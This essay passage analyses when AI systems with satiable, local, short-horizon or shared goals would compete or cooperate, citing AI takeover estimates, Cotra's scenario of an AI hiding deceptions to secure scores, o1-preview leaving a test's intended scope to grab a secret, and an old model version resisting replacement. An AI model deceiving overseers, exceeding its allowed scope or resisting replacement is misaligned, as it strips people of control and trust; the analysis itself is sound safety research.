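A designer might try to avoid endless precautions by telling the AI to stop once the car is 99.9% certain to stay red. Economists call an agent that accepts any good-enough outcome a satisficer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we just make it lazy?* that satisficing AIs are not stable. A lazy AI might find that the easiest way to finish its work is to build a harder-working AI, and it would not object to removing its own laziness if that were also easy.

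This shows that laziness alone doesn't prevent an AI from building a dangerous successor, but not that the AI would build one. A satisficer is indifferent among all the plans that pass its threshold, and many of them involve no successor. An AI that minimises effort has a stronger reason to build one, but its successor might not want what it wants, which is the same problem people face now with AI. If the car is already red, a new superintelligence could endanger it.

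Yudkowsky and Soares regard such arguments, including the one about adding up wants, as simplifications of a deeper claim. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they suggest that a tendency to push the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than a tendency to push a little, but not too much, and never to build anything that pushes harder. They predict that training could produce only superficial laziness in a very capable AI. The mathematics of satiable utility can't settle this prediction, because it is about how training shapes minds.

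Yudkowsky uses Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn, as an example of persistence without passion. A version that needlessly gave up a pawn or two would be no simpler to build. But while Omohundro's chess robot would try to acquire a faster processor, Stockfish never does, because it only considers legal chess moves. So a program can try extremely hard to achieve a goal without taking any action outside a narrow range.

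Keeping a general-purpose AI within such limits is harder. In a computer-security test of OpenAI's o1-preview, the software it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found the host machine's controls exposed, and used them to start a new copy of the software with a command that printed the secret text it was looking for. It achieved a finite goal by going outside the intended scope of the test, though persistence in reaching a goal doesn't imply a desire for more afterward.

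Carlsmith hopes to limit what AIs are willing to do as well as what they are able to do. An agent that refuses to lie judges each act by whether it would be a lie, rather than trying to minimise the total number of lies, so it may refuse to lie now even if that leads it to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI could check whether each act follows its instructions, and refuse to seize a power station because nobody told it to. Carlsmith concedes that an AI pursuing a long-term goal might find ways round such rules, such as a route to power that involves no lies. A more capable AI will find more of these routes.

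Companies also have a financial reason to build persistent AIs. Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI's model escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect AIs that work hard, but as Carlsmith notes, customers want results over months or years, and there is little commercial demand for an AI that cares about every galaxy for the rest of time.

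### Earth's share of the sunlight

Even an AI with a definite satiation point could be disastrous for people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it might need a whole solar system or galaxy. If it needed less, it would still begin on Earth, and the most direct way to reach other resources might use up the planet. They compare this to how people have endangered chimpanzees. Very few people want chimpanzees to die out, but people want land and wood, and they can take the chimpanzees' forests without giving up anything they already have.

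Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development reply that the solar system is so large that an AI would have no use for Earth. The amount at stake is easy to estimate. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area πr², where r is its radius, out of a sphere of area 4πd², where d is its distance from the Sun. Its share is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)².

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth.

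Yudkowsky argues that an AI has no reason to spare Earth just because it would apparently give up very little by doing so. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it; he would have to want to. People might not be able to buy the sunlight either, since the AI might produce more with it than they could offer in exchange.

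Suppose an AI's utility is the fraction of the Sun's output it collects, plus k if people survive. It will leave the gap only if k exceeds 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Very slight concern for people, such as a k of one billionth, would therefore be enough, but an AI with a k of zero would take the sunlight however little it gained. An AI satisfied by less than the Sun's full output would lose nothing by leaving the gap, so any positive k would be enough. If k were zero, though, it would have no reason to avoid destroying Earth for convenience.

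Yudkowsky adds that if developers knew how to make an AI care about people, they wouldn't need to rely on the solar system being large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone together uses about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But an indifferent AI could use both Earth and the Sun. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the living matter in a square metre yields about ten times the energy that the same area receives from the Sun in a day.

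Christiano agrees that an AI with no concern for people would have a motive to take their resources, but he thinks slight concern is quite likely. He estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature, respecting gods they don't believe in and many other minor concerns.

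His main evidence is that people devote more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* collects this argument and the replies to it. Humans are the only intelligent species we can examine, but their behavior is still evidence against the idea that such concern is extremely rare. AI systems also learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well.

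Soares accepts that people might have a decent future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on them in exactly the right way, but he doubts that it would care in the right way. If he could give all fish what they want for $5, he would rather spend the money helping them develop into creatures that understand friendship. An AI might similarly change people to suit its other wants. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants every human wish without safeguards, so humanity dies out as soon as someone wishes for it. They also imagine an AI that values all animals roughly equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous.

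A commenter in the same debate objected that people spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but much more on meat, milk and eggs. A small concern for the weak protects them only if no larger desire conflicts with it. Another commenter expected competition to eliminate AIs that spent anything on people, unless the AIs learned to cooperate first.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, reducing its eventual resources by less than a billionth. But he notes that an AI's slight concern for people might still not be enough to protect them. An impatient AI might mind a month's delay much more, though it would also have less reason to take over in the first place. AIs racing each other might be unable to risk the delay. An AI might also never get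 round to protecting people because it cared so little about them, or it might keep them alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AIs that had taken over would care at least slightly about people, and about a 20% chance that this would not be enough. He still expects about half of all people to die in a takeover, partly because killing them could help an AI win. A reader who found much of his reasoning plausible estimated about a 1% chance that training would produce such concern. Nobody has data from which to derive these numbers. Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system doesn't protect anyone, but his argument doesn't establish whether AIs would care slightly about people, and we can't settle that from experience with one intelligent species.

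### Satisfying an AI's cheap wants

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers satisfy an AI's unintended wants when this takes few resources, instead of letting the AI look for ways to satisfy them itself. Unlike Forethought's plan to train AIs to be risk-averse, this proposal starts from wants that an AI has acquired by accident.

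The most likely candidate is a desire for high training scores for their own sake. A company can award a perfect score at almost no cost. If the AI wants the score to affect its training, the company can apply the resulting update to a copy of the model and never use that copy. Desires that don't qualify include disabling monitoring, controlling events in the distant future, and influencing the version of the model that does the company's most important work.

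The developers would find the right payment by experiment:

1. Take a typical task and fix a neutral outcome that the AI receives if it is caught undermining its developers, such as its average recent score.
2. Choose a target, for example 99%.
3. Offer the AI either a guaranteed payment S, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, or a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most and the neutral outcome otherwise. Adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent.
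4. Repeat this for other tasks. In ordinary use, pay S unless the AI appears to be undermining its developers.

If the neutral outcome is worth 0 and the AI's favourite cheap outcome is worth 1, the payment is worth 0.99, leaving out the bonus. Suppose the AI could get its favourite outcome by subversion with probability p, and would otherwise receive the neutral outcome. If it thinks the developers will pay with probability q, it prefers to cooperate as long as

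p < 0.99 × q.

If q is 90%, for instance, subversion would need a better than 89% chance of success. The developers have to deliver every outcome they offer during the experiment, or the AI will have no reason to trust them later. So they can't test some wants this way, such as an AI's wish to be stored permanently. They will either store the AI or not, and can't honestly vary the outcome between trials.

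The proposal is meant to prevent a pattern that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes. In her scenario, an AI called Alex sometimes deceives its developers to get higher scores. They punish the deceptions they notice, so Alex gets better at hiding its deceptions and eventually takes over to secure its scores for good. If the developers had guaranteed Alex a perfect score for cooperating, it would have had little to gain from deception.

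Redwood Research also hopes that satisfying an AI's wants would improve its work on tasks that people find hard to check. An AI that wants high scores may produce safety research that looks good but contains hidden flaws. If it already had the score, any genuine desire to help would have more influence on its work. Outsiders would also have less to offer a satisfied AI as a bribe.

In two trials of a version of the experiment, Claude 4.6 Opus could choose either $50 for charity plus $5 for good work, or a 90% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it most wanted. In one trial, Claude reluctantly chose the donation. In the other, it declined to choose and said that it had no hidden preferences of this kind. These results show very little about what Claude wants, because there were only two trials, the gamble in the first could never beat the guaranteed option, and Claude had read a draft of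 the proposal that described such preferences as unintended. An AI might also hide its wants because it expected disapproval or doubted that the developers would keep their promise.

That doubt would be reasonable, because developers control much of what an AI believes, including what it believes about past payments. In an interview with Wiblin, Forethought's Will MacAskill recommends building institutions that let people make credible contracts with AIs. Such institutions would raise q, but Redwood Research accepts that satisfying wants that take few resources to satisfy, like Forethought's payments, will not control systems vastly more powerful than people. Weaker systems could also rebel if they overestimated their chances. Their choices between artificial lotteries might not show how they judge their own abilities.

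Guaranteeing an AI a high score might also make it try less hard. The desire for a high score may keep it working after its code has failed ten tests, and an AI already assured of one could give up sooner. Developers could train it to keep trying, but that might make it care so much about success that the guaranteed score no longer satisfied it. However, an AI that tries less hard once its score is guaranteed probably wasn't pursuing high scores single-mindedly enough to take over the world for them.

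The most serious problem arises when an AI has both modest and ambitious wants. Suppose 90% of its utility comes from modest wants and 10% from a desire for power. If it trusts its developers, the payment gives it 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 of the utility it could get from a successful takeover, so it still has strong reason to avoid a risky attempt. But if it could advance its ambition without being caught, for example by quietly doing bad safety research, the payment would not restrain it. With its modest wants satisfied, it might make such decisions almost entirely out of its desire for power.

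Developers therefore need evidence that nearly all of an AI's unintended wants take little to satisfy, which is much harder to get than evidence that some do. Redwood Research considers the proposal most promising for early AIs that largely want to help, cannot yet overpower their developers, and do safety research that people struggle to check. If developers are still unsure whether an AI has hidden ambitions, Redwood suggests satisfying the wants of at least some of the instances doing this research, so that the work doesn't all depend on one guess about what the AI wants.

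## Agents that care only about a place, a time or a task

An AI could want as much as it can get and still leave most of the universe to others, if what it wants can happen in only one place. An agent is locally caring if its utility depends only on what happens in some region, during some period or within some task. Examples are an agent that wants the solar system to contain as many orchids as possible and an agent that cares only about the code it will hand in this afternoon.

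Agents with such narrow concerns can still want vast resources. The orchid grower has no satiation point, so if it could bring energy and matter home from other stars without loss, it would want all of it. Suppose its home region contains 10 units of resources and the rest of the world contains 90, its utility is the number of units it can use at home, and a fraction m of what it ships home survives the journey. It can live in peace with its 10 units, or fight for all 100 and lose its home if it fails. If its chance of winning is p, fighting has an expected utility of p × (10 + 90m), so it prefers to fight when p exceeds 10 / (10 + 90m).

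| Fraction of a shipment that arrives | Chance of winning above which the agent fights |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 92% |
| None | Never better |

In the first row, the agent behaves exactly like a linear agent that doesn't care where things happen. Caring about only one region keeps it peaceful only if shipping resources there uses up much of them. Electricity travels between cities with little loss, so an AI that cared only about one data centre could still compete for power across a whole grid. Moving matter quickly between galaxies, by contrast, would burn much of it as fuel. Low shipping losses also endanger anyone outside the region, because the agent has no reason of its own to leave anything there intact.

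### Near and far galaxies

When resources are hard to move, agents that prefer different places can trade ownership of them. Suppose there are 10 near galaxies and 10 far ones, and A and B each own half of each kind. A values a near galaxy at 3 and a far one at 1, while B values them the other way round. Each starts with 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20 units of value. If A trades its far galaxies for B's near ones, each has 10 × 3 = 30.

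Both agents have linear utility, so neither values additional galaxies less as it gets more of them. In the earlier example of a fight that destroyed nothing, two linear agents had nothing to gain from a deal. Here, a fight over all 20 galaxies at even odds is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20 to each agent, while the swap gives each of them 30. A deal is still possible if A is much stronger. With a 90% chance of winning, A expects 36 from a fight and B expects 4. A could take the 10 near galaxies and 6 of the far ones, for a total value to A of 36, and leave B with 4 far galaxies, which are worth 12 to B.

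If each agent values its favourite kind r times as much as the other kind, the swap multiplies the value of what it holds by 2r / (r + 1). This is 1 when r is 1, 1.5 when r is 3, and close to 2 when r is very large. The gain can't exceed a factor of two because each agent started with half of what it most wanted. An agent that cared only about near galaxies but started with a tenth of each kind could gain up to a factor of ten, since a partner with no use for near galaxies might trade the other nine tenths of them for the agent's tenth of the far ones.

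Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill describe such a minority in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They imagine a society in which most people hold common-sense ethical views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the universe to contain as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia while the utilitarians settled every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would get almost the best future they could imagine. By Sandberg and colleagues' estimate, the Milky Way contains less than a billionth of the matter that a fast expansion could reach, so the utilitarians would give up almost nothing.

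The majority in this case cares about one place and also wants little, since a single galaxy is enough for it. The swap of near and far galaxies is better evidence for the value of local caring, because nobody in that example ever has enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect differences over location and kinds of resources to survive even in a technologically mature society. For example, one group might want habitable planets while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space.

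### Early and late resources

Agents can trade across time in the same way. Suppose 10 units become available this year and another 10 in a century, and A and B each own half of both batches. A values an early unit at 3 and a late one at 1, while B values both at 1. A's share is therefore worth 20 to A, and B's is worth 10 to B. If A trades its 5 late units for 3 of B's early ones, A has 8 early units, worth 24 to A, and B has 2 early and 10 late units, worth 12 to B, so each is a fifth better off by its own standards.

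Agents that want the same thing can still choose to spend on it at different times if some are more patient than others. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) modelled private donors who pay for a shared good but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest versions of the model, the more patient donors spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later.

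How long a trade across time lasts depends on what kind of impatience A has. If A cares only about this century, it will have no use for the late units when they arrive, and B can collect them without trouble. But if A always cares most about the present, it will want those units back in a hundred years and, like a borrower who has already spent the loan, will have a motive to break the contract.

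A short horizon also makes conquest less useful. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Breaking into extra computers might help in principle, but the AI may not have time to break in and then use them. How short a horizon must be to be safe depends on how fast an AI can gain power and use it, so a week might be safe for one system but not for its successor. An AI might also end up with a much longer horizon by accident, for instance if training it to be harmless made it want to minimise harm in the distant future.

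The idea that a short horizon makes for peace contradicts a familiar result about cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents who care about the future have a reason to cooperate, since a partner they cheat today can punish them tomorrow. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, studied rivals who can eliminate each other. If the two sides settle, both must go on paying for weapons in every round. If they fight, they lose part of the prize once, but the winner keeps everything afterwards and never has to arm again. Let D be the amount that a fight destroys, E the two sides' combined spending on arms per round, and p the probability that there will be another round. Fighting is then the better choice for both if

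p > D / (D + E).

They tested this on 72 students in Los Angeles. The prize was 100 points a round, each side spent 30 on arms, and a fight destroyed 30, so fighting had a higher expected payoff than settling if p was above 30/90, or a third. The instructions used neutral words, "split" for a settlement and "flip" for a fight, and either player could force a flip.

| Chance of another round | Points each expects from settling | Points each expects from fighting | Choices to fight |
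|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% |

Most students responded to the length of the future roughly as the model predicts, but they hardly responded to the size of the gain. Between the last two rows, the advantage of fighting rose from 15 points to 75, while the share of students who chose to fight rose by only three percentage points. The experiment is weaker evidence about war, because its rules guaranteed that one victory would end the conflict permanently, whereas real conquerors face revolts and new rivals.

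*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) presents an earlier model in which conflict wastes more when agents value the future more and when resources could grow faster. If winning early means owning all the later growth, patient agents have more to fight about, whereas Drexler expected growth to make rivals less greedy.

### Agents limited to a task

Two copies of Stockfish playing each other have completely opposed goals, since one wins only if the other loses. But they don't compete for the electricity they both use, because they can only choose legal chess moves, and none of those can cut off the opponent's power.

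A general-purpose AI that wanted only to win the same game might well cut off the power. Its goal would be as narrow as Stockfish's, but it could consider anything that might lead to a win. Stockfish is safe because its actions are limited. The security test of o1-preview showed that a narrow goal is not enough to make an AI safe without such a limit.

According to Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an encyclopedia-style entry on AI safety, a properly limited goal must be one that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The entry's main example gives the enchanted broomstick in Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* a utility of 1 if a cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. Although this goal looks limited in every way, the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods because,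 like the AI that wanted a red car, it can never be certain that it has succeeded.

The broomstick has a deadline, unlike an AI that wants to protect the car forever. It has no use for anything it could seize only after one o'clock, and it can do only so much damage before then. A deadline a thousand years away would limit the damage much less.

Arbital suggests repairing the broomstick by making it a satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. This doesn't rule out a plan that floods the workshop or destroys the world after one o'clock, since the goal penalizes neither. Limits on effort also have to apply to the system's components. If one component keeps trying to make memory use more efficient without any stopping point, the AI as a whole is not properly limited, even if its main goal is.

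Task-limited agents can still take part in a competition for energy, even if they don't care who wins it. Suppose two companies each run a million coding agents, none of which wants anything beyond its own afternoon's work. The companies will still bid against each other for electricity for as long as customers pay for code. The agents' limited goals stop them from starting a conflict themselves, but don't limit how much electricity the companies want.

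### Two claims on one place

Local caring makes trade easier when agents care about different places, but when they care about the same one, it can rule out any deal that benefits both. If A and B in the 20-galaxy example both value a near galaxy at 3 and a far one at 1, their utilities add up to 40 however they divide the galaxies, so the game is zero-sum. One agent can still compensate the other for a near galaxy with three far ones. If neither values far galaxies at all, no number of them can make up for the loss of a near one.

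Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar problem with beliefs. Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship is supremely important, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob each probably have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with each other, even though they seem to have more in common, because nobody can worship both gods in a single act. If Annie and Bob only wanted to use the same temple, they could take turns, unless one believed the other's prayers defiled it.

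People are attached to Earth, so an AI that would be equally happy in another star system can offer to leave Earth to them. An AI that wants to manage as much of human life as possible can't make that offer, because it cares only about the place where people already live. Developers train today's systems almost entirely on human writing and for work on Earth, which makes the second kind of AI at least as plausible as the first. How much this matters also depends on the size of the place, since an AI attached to one building is easy to accommodate.

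Agents that care about different places may still clash if one of them must control the surrounding area to keep its own place safe. Suppose A cares only about keeping its homeland, and its chance of keeping it equals its share of the world's 100 units of resources. Each extra unit adds one percentage point to that chance, so A competes for outside resources just as a linear agent would, though it has no other use for them. If 20 units were enough to hold off any attacker, A would want only 20. So whether an agent with local wants behaves like a satiable or an insatiable agent can depend entirely on whether defence is easier than attack.

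Dividing the galaxies between common-sense and utilitarian groups is an extreme case of this problem, since the people of the Milky Way would have neighbours with billions of times their resources. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts practically unbreakable. Sandberg's suggestion that owners could destroy their holdings rather than let an invader profit from them is less help here. People who love a place for its own sake might prefer to see it conquered than destroyed, and an invader who knew this would not believe their threat.

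### Do the patient inherit everything?

When A traded its late units for early ones, B ended up owning everything that would arrive in a century. If many agents make such trades, the most patient may come to own nearly everything. The economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that, in the long run, society would divide into patient households that owned all the capital and impatient ones that owned none. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for a model economy with a fixed number of households that cannot borrow. In that model, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time.

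Saving can produce this result without any trade or conquest. Suppose that capital grows by 5% a year, that patient agents reinvest everything, and that the others spend enough that their holdings grow by only 4%. If the two groups start with equal holdings, the patient agents own 72% of the total after a century and more than 99% after five centuries. If the patient agents start with 1%, they need about 480 years to reach half.

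Patient organisations have not come to dominate so far. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson notes that returns on investment have long been well above the economy's growth rate, so such organisations could have bought influence over the future cheaply. He considers three reasons why they haven't. Our time preferences may still be set by genetic selection, which favours valuing a child half as much as oneself because a child carries only half of each parent's genes. People may be too bad at long-term planning and too inclined to steal from large funds. Or cultures may not yet have learned how to make and carry out long plans. Hanson favours the last explanation, and in *Long Views Are Coming* he predicts that competition will eventually produce organisations that take a long view and come to dominate.

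Christiano offers a different explanation in *Machine intelligence and capital*. The most valuable resource has always been people, and nobody can own the next generation or fix its values. If machines replace human labour, most wealth will consist of things that an owner can control and pass on intact, and the simple model of patient accumulation may become roughly true. Christiano considers this plausible but far from certain. If he is right, the resources that people, and perhaps machines, control soon after AI matches human abilities could determine how much influence their values have for a very long time.

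There are also theoretical exceptions. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin) adds a stream of new agents who start with no wealth, and finds that less patient agents can then keep some of the capital permanently. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) shows that where order depends on threats of punishment, evolution can favour impatience in one group while favouring patience in another. And if the most important decisions come early and are hard to reverse, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, slow accumulation may come too late to affect them.

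Willingness to take risks could concentrate ownership much faster. Suppose a distant cluster contains three galaxies, but there is a 50% chance that aliens have already settled all of them. An agent with square-root utility and no other property would rather have one nearby galaxy for certain, because the galaxy gives it a utility of 1 and a claim on the cluster gives it an expected utility of about 0.87. An agent with linear utility values the same claim at 1.5 galaxies, so it would give up a nearby galaxy for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* predicts that agents with diminishing utility will trade away most of their resources to linear agents in this way.

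These sales are voluntary, and the sellers keep the safe, nearby resources they value most. But once impatient and cautious agents have sold their claims to the rest, most of the universe may belong to agents that are patient, value resources linearly and don't care where those resources are. These agents have no differences over place, time or risk that would let them trade, and Forethought expects agents with such views to gain little from compromising with each other.

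## Agents with identical goals and agents with unrelated goals

Patient agents that value resources linearly and don't care where those resources are have little to trade. They could still live in harmony if they all want the same thing done with the universe. Telling whether they do takes some care, because two agents can follow the same rule and want different outcomes.

Suppose one unit of energy makes one paperclip, and A and B have 100 units between them. If each agent's utility is the total number of paperclips in the world, neither has an intrinsic preference about who holds the energy. Every division produces 100 paperclips, and a fight that burns 20 units lowers each agent's utility by 20, so they are playing a common-payoff game. Now suppose each agent's utility is the amount of energy it holds. The two goals are worded identically, but "it" refers to A in A's goal and to B in B's.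 A goal that refers in this way to the agent that has it is called indexical. With these goals, A and B become the linear rivals of the earlier examples, who will settle only on a split that gives A between 40 and 60 units.

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a similar distinction between moral theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. For example, everyone can share the aim that no child goes hungry. But if a theory gives each parent the aim of keeping their own children from going hungry, two parents who both hold it may compete for the last loaf of bread.

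Suppose B holds all the energy and uses it just as A would have. A has lost nothing if it wants paperclips, but it has lost everything if it wants energy for itself.

### Copies of one AI

Copies of an AI share their code and parameters, but they don't necessarily share aims. In Parfit's terms, copies that value payments to each other as much as payments to themselves have common aims, while copies that value only their own payments have agent-relative aims. Forethought calls these extremes "equal caring" and "zero caring".

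Copies may also fall between the extremes. Let c be the weight an agent gives to a unit in the other's hands:

U_A = A's units + c × B's units.

If both agents have the same c, and a fight at even odds burns 20 of the 100 units, the fight is worth 40 × (1 + c) to A. A deal that gives A x units is worth x + c × (100 − x). For any c below 1, A therefore accepts the deal if

x ≥ (40 − 60c) / (1 − c).

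| Weight on the other's units, c | A's share in an acceptable deal, if fighting is free | If fighting burns 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 only | 40 to 60 |
| 0.25 | 50 only | 33 to 67 |
| 0.5 | 50 only | 20 to 80 |
| 0.9 | 50 only | 0 to 100 |
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

The middle column shows that when fighting costs nothing, even agents that give each other's units a weight of c = 0.9 have nothing to negotiate about, because their utilities add up to 100 × (1 + c) however they divide the stock. The game remains zero-sum until they share the goal completely. But caring about the other's holdings reduces what each agent can gain by winning, so less waste is enough to make fighting pointless. Once c reaches two thirds, A would rather hand over everything than enter a fight that destroys 20 units.

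Copies that care about each other as much as themselves are not necessarily safer for people than copies that care only about themselves. Suppose a copy could break a rule in a way that earned 999 other copies $1 each but cost it $394 in future wages. A copy that values every copy's dollars equally would break the rule for a net gain of $605, while one that cares only about itself would refuse. A company could also pay a selfish copy to report on the others. A shared goal keeps copies from fighting among themselves, but it also makes it easier for them to act together against someone else.

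Indexical aims can also come from ordinary instructions. If a company tells every copy of its assistant to get the best price for the customer it is serving, two copies may be on opposite sides of a sale. On a much larger scale, Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can use it to run simulations of themselves. They would all have the same kind of wish, but one person's simulations would not satisfy another person's wish.

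### How agents that share a goal can still fail

Suppose agents A and B both want to save as much energy as possible, and two power stations, each worth 50 units, are about to break down. Each agent has time to repair one station, and they can't communicate. If they are exact copies that see the same information and never choose at random, they will both go to the same station and lose the other. If each tosses a coin, they will go to different stations half the time and save 75 units on average. A rule that sends the copy with the lower serial number to the northern station and the other copy to the southern one would save all 100. The agents have no conflict, but having the same goal and reasoning leads them to the same station unless something else differs between them, such as their coin tosses or serial numbers.

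Agents with a common aim can also disagree about how to achieve it. Two people may both want to reduce poverty abroad, while one believes foreign aid does so and the other believes it props up corrupt governments. In the paperclip case, suppose A is sure that its own machine makes two paperclips per unit of energy and B's makes one, while B is equally sure of the reverse. If A gets x of the 100 units, A expects 100 + x paperclips in total and B expects 200 − x. The two estimates always add to 300, so unless a fight would waste something, the agents are as opposed as if each wanted the energy for itself.

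In this example, each agent values a unit held by the other half as much as one of its own, so the row for c = 0.5 applies. If a fight would use up 20 units, both accept any split that gives A between 20 and 80. Unlike a real clash of goals, this dispute can be resolved with evidence. The agents could run both machines for an hour and count the paperclips, and the one that was wrong would then want to give up its energy.

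Doubt about the other agent's goal is harder to remove. Two agents might want to build exactly the same house but be unable to inspect each other's goals. Each may reason that if it is destroyed, it can't rely on anyone else to build the house correctly. It therefore gathers materials to defend itself and may end up fighting the other agent for them, even though either one would have built the house they both wanted.

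The same formula covers this case. If A thinks there is a probability q that B shares its goal, and B's work would otherwise be worthless to A, a unit in B's hands is worth q to A on average. Defences can then increase the suspicion that led to them. Suppose A is initially 90% confident that B shares its goal, and believes that an agent with the same goal would build a wall 30% of the time, and one with a different goal 90% of the time. When B builds a wall, A's confidence falls to 75%. A second piece of equally strong evidence reduces it to 50%, and a third to 25%. At 90% or 75%, A would give up everything to avoid a fight. At 50% it insists on at least 20 units, and at 25% on at least 33. If B interprets A's preparations in the same way, both will demand more, though neither has changed its goal.

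People face this problem with any AI that behaves as if it shares their aims. The AI faces it too if it can't tell whether people mean what they say.

### Goals that differ in one detail

Like doubt, a real difference in goals can make allies compete, even if the difference is tiny. Suppose A values only metal paperclips and B values only plastic ones. Although their goals sound almost the same, they are as opposed over energy as either would be to an orchid grower, because neither gives any weight to the other's success. If A instead valued a plastic paperclip at 0.99 of a metal one, and B felt the same way in reverse, each would prefer surrender to a fight that burned just over half a unit out of 100. To judge how opposed two agents are, we therefore need to know how much each values the closest substitute for what it wants, since the wording of their goals is a poor guide.

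One reason to expect similar goals to produce more competition than unrelated ones is that the agents need the same materials. An agent that wants blue steel paperclips can trade its water for an orchid grower's steel, but it can't make that trade with an agent that wants red steel paperclips, because both need steel. An agent that wants metal paperclips needs ore and one that wants plastic paperclips needs oil, so by this measure they compete less than the agents that want red and blue ones.

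An agent may also regard something close to its goal as worse than nothing. In the earlier example, where Annie and Bob worship different gods, Annie might see Bob's worship as blasphemy but have no such objection to Claudia's nature reserves. A negative c represents her attitude to Bob's worship, and it narrows the range of acceptable deals just as spite does. Similarly, an agent that hates counterfeit paperclips would rather lose energy to an orchid grower than to a maker of the wrong kind of paperclip. If Annie and Bob instead both want people to worship the true god, whichever that is, they share a goal and disagree about a fact, but unlike the agents with the two machines, they have no agreed way to test it.

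Successive versions of an AI system are another likely source of such rivalries. A developer that adjusts a model's training may turn an agent that wants blue paperclips into one that wants red ones, then give the new version the old one's servers and customers. If the old version valued only blue paperclips, it would lose its resources to an agent whose success it didn't value at all, and it would know roughly when this would happen. If it valued red paperclips nearly as much, it would have little reason to resist. Nobody knows how much an AI with an accidental goal would value outcomes close to the ones it wants, so we can't predict the number of serious rivalries from the number of small differences between versions.

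### An experiment with selfish and shared instructions

In July 2026, *The Energy Society* tested five language-model agents with either an indexical goal, under which each agent was told to maximise its own energy, or a common goal, under which each was told to maximise the total energy of all the agents. Each version ran five times, for up to 30 rounds per run.

The agents earned energy by answering exam questions, which paid 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. Several agents could attempt the same question, but those that answered correctly had to split the reward. Generating text cost energy according to the formula

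cost = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) and S is the size of the model in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens therefore cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units and a 9-billion-parameter model 45. In each round, the agents first recommended actions to each other, then each chose whether to attempt a question, donate energy or stay idle. An agent that ran out of energy shut down, and only a donation could revive it.

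| Model (billions of parameters) | Rounds active: own energy | Rounds active: group energy | Earned per unit spent: own energy | Earned per unit spent: group energy | Share of actions that were donations: group energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B (4) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (4) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 9% |
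| Qwen3-8B (8) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (9) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0% |

Under the selfish instruction, no agent donated anything. Under the shared instruction, nearly all donations went to the two larger models, which received 28 and 31 over the five runs. No other agent received more than three. The donations kept the larger models running longer but depleted some of the donors. Gemma shut down at least once in two of the five runs and the small Qwen model in one, whereas neither had shut down under the selfish instruction.

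These donations probably reduced the group's total energy, which they were meant to increase. Energy that an agent kept still counted towards that total, while the largest model, once revived, gained on average only about 0.36 units for each unit it spent. The small models' ratios also fell, but this is weaker evidence of waste because the ratios appear to count donations as spending, and a donation only moves energy within the group. The donors had the right goal for cooperation but seem to have misjudged who would use the energy well.

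In both versions, however, the researchers also told the agents that their primary motivation was to survive, so the shared instruction didn't give them a purely common aim. An agent that donated until it shut down put the group ahead of its own survival, but it's unclear whether it revived the others to raise the total or because everyone's survival seemed important. When the researchers stopped deducting more energy per token from larger models, no agent ran out of energy and none donated, which suggests that donations were meant to rescue other agents rather than to share wealth.

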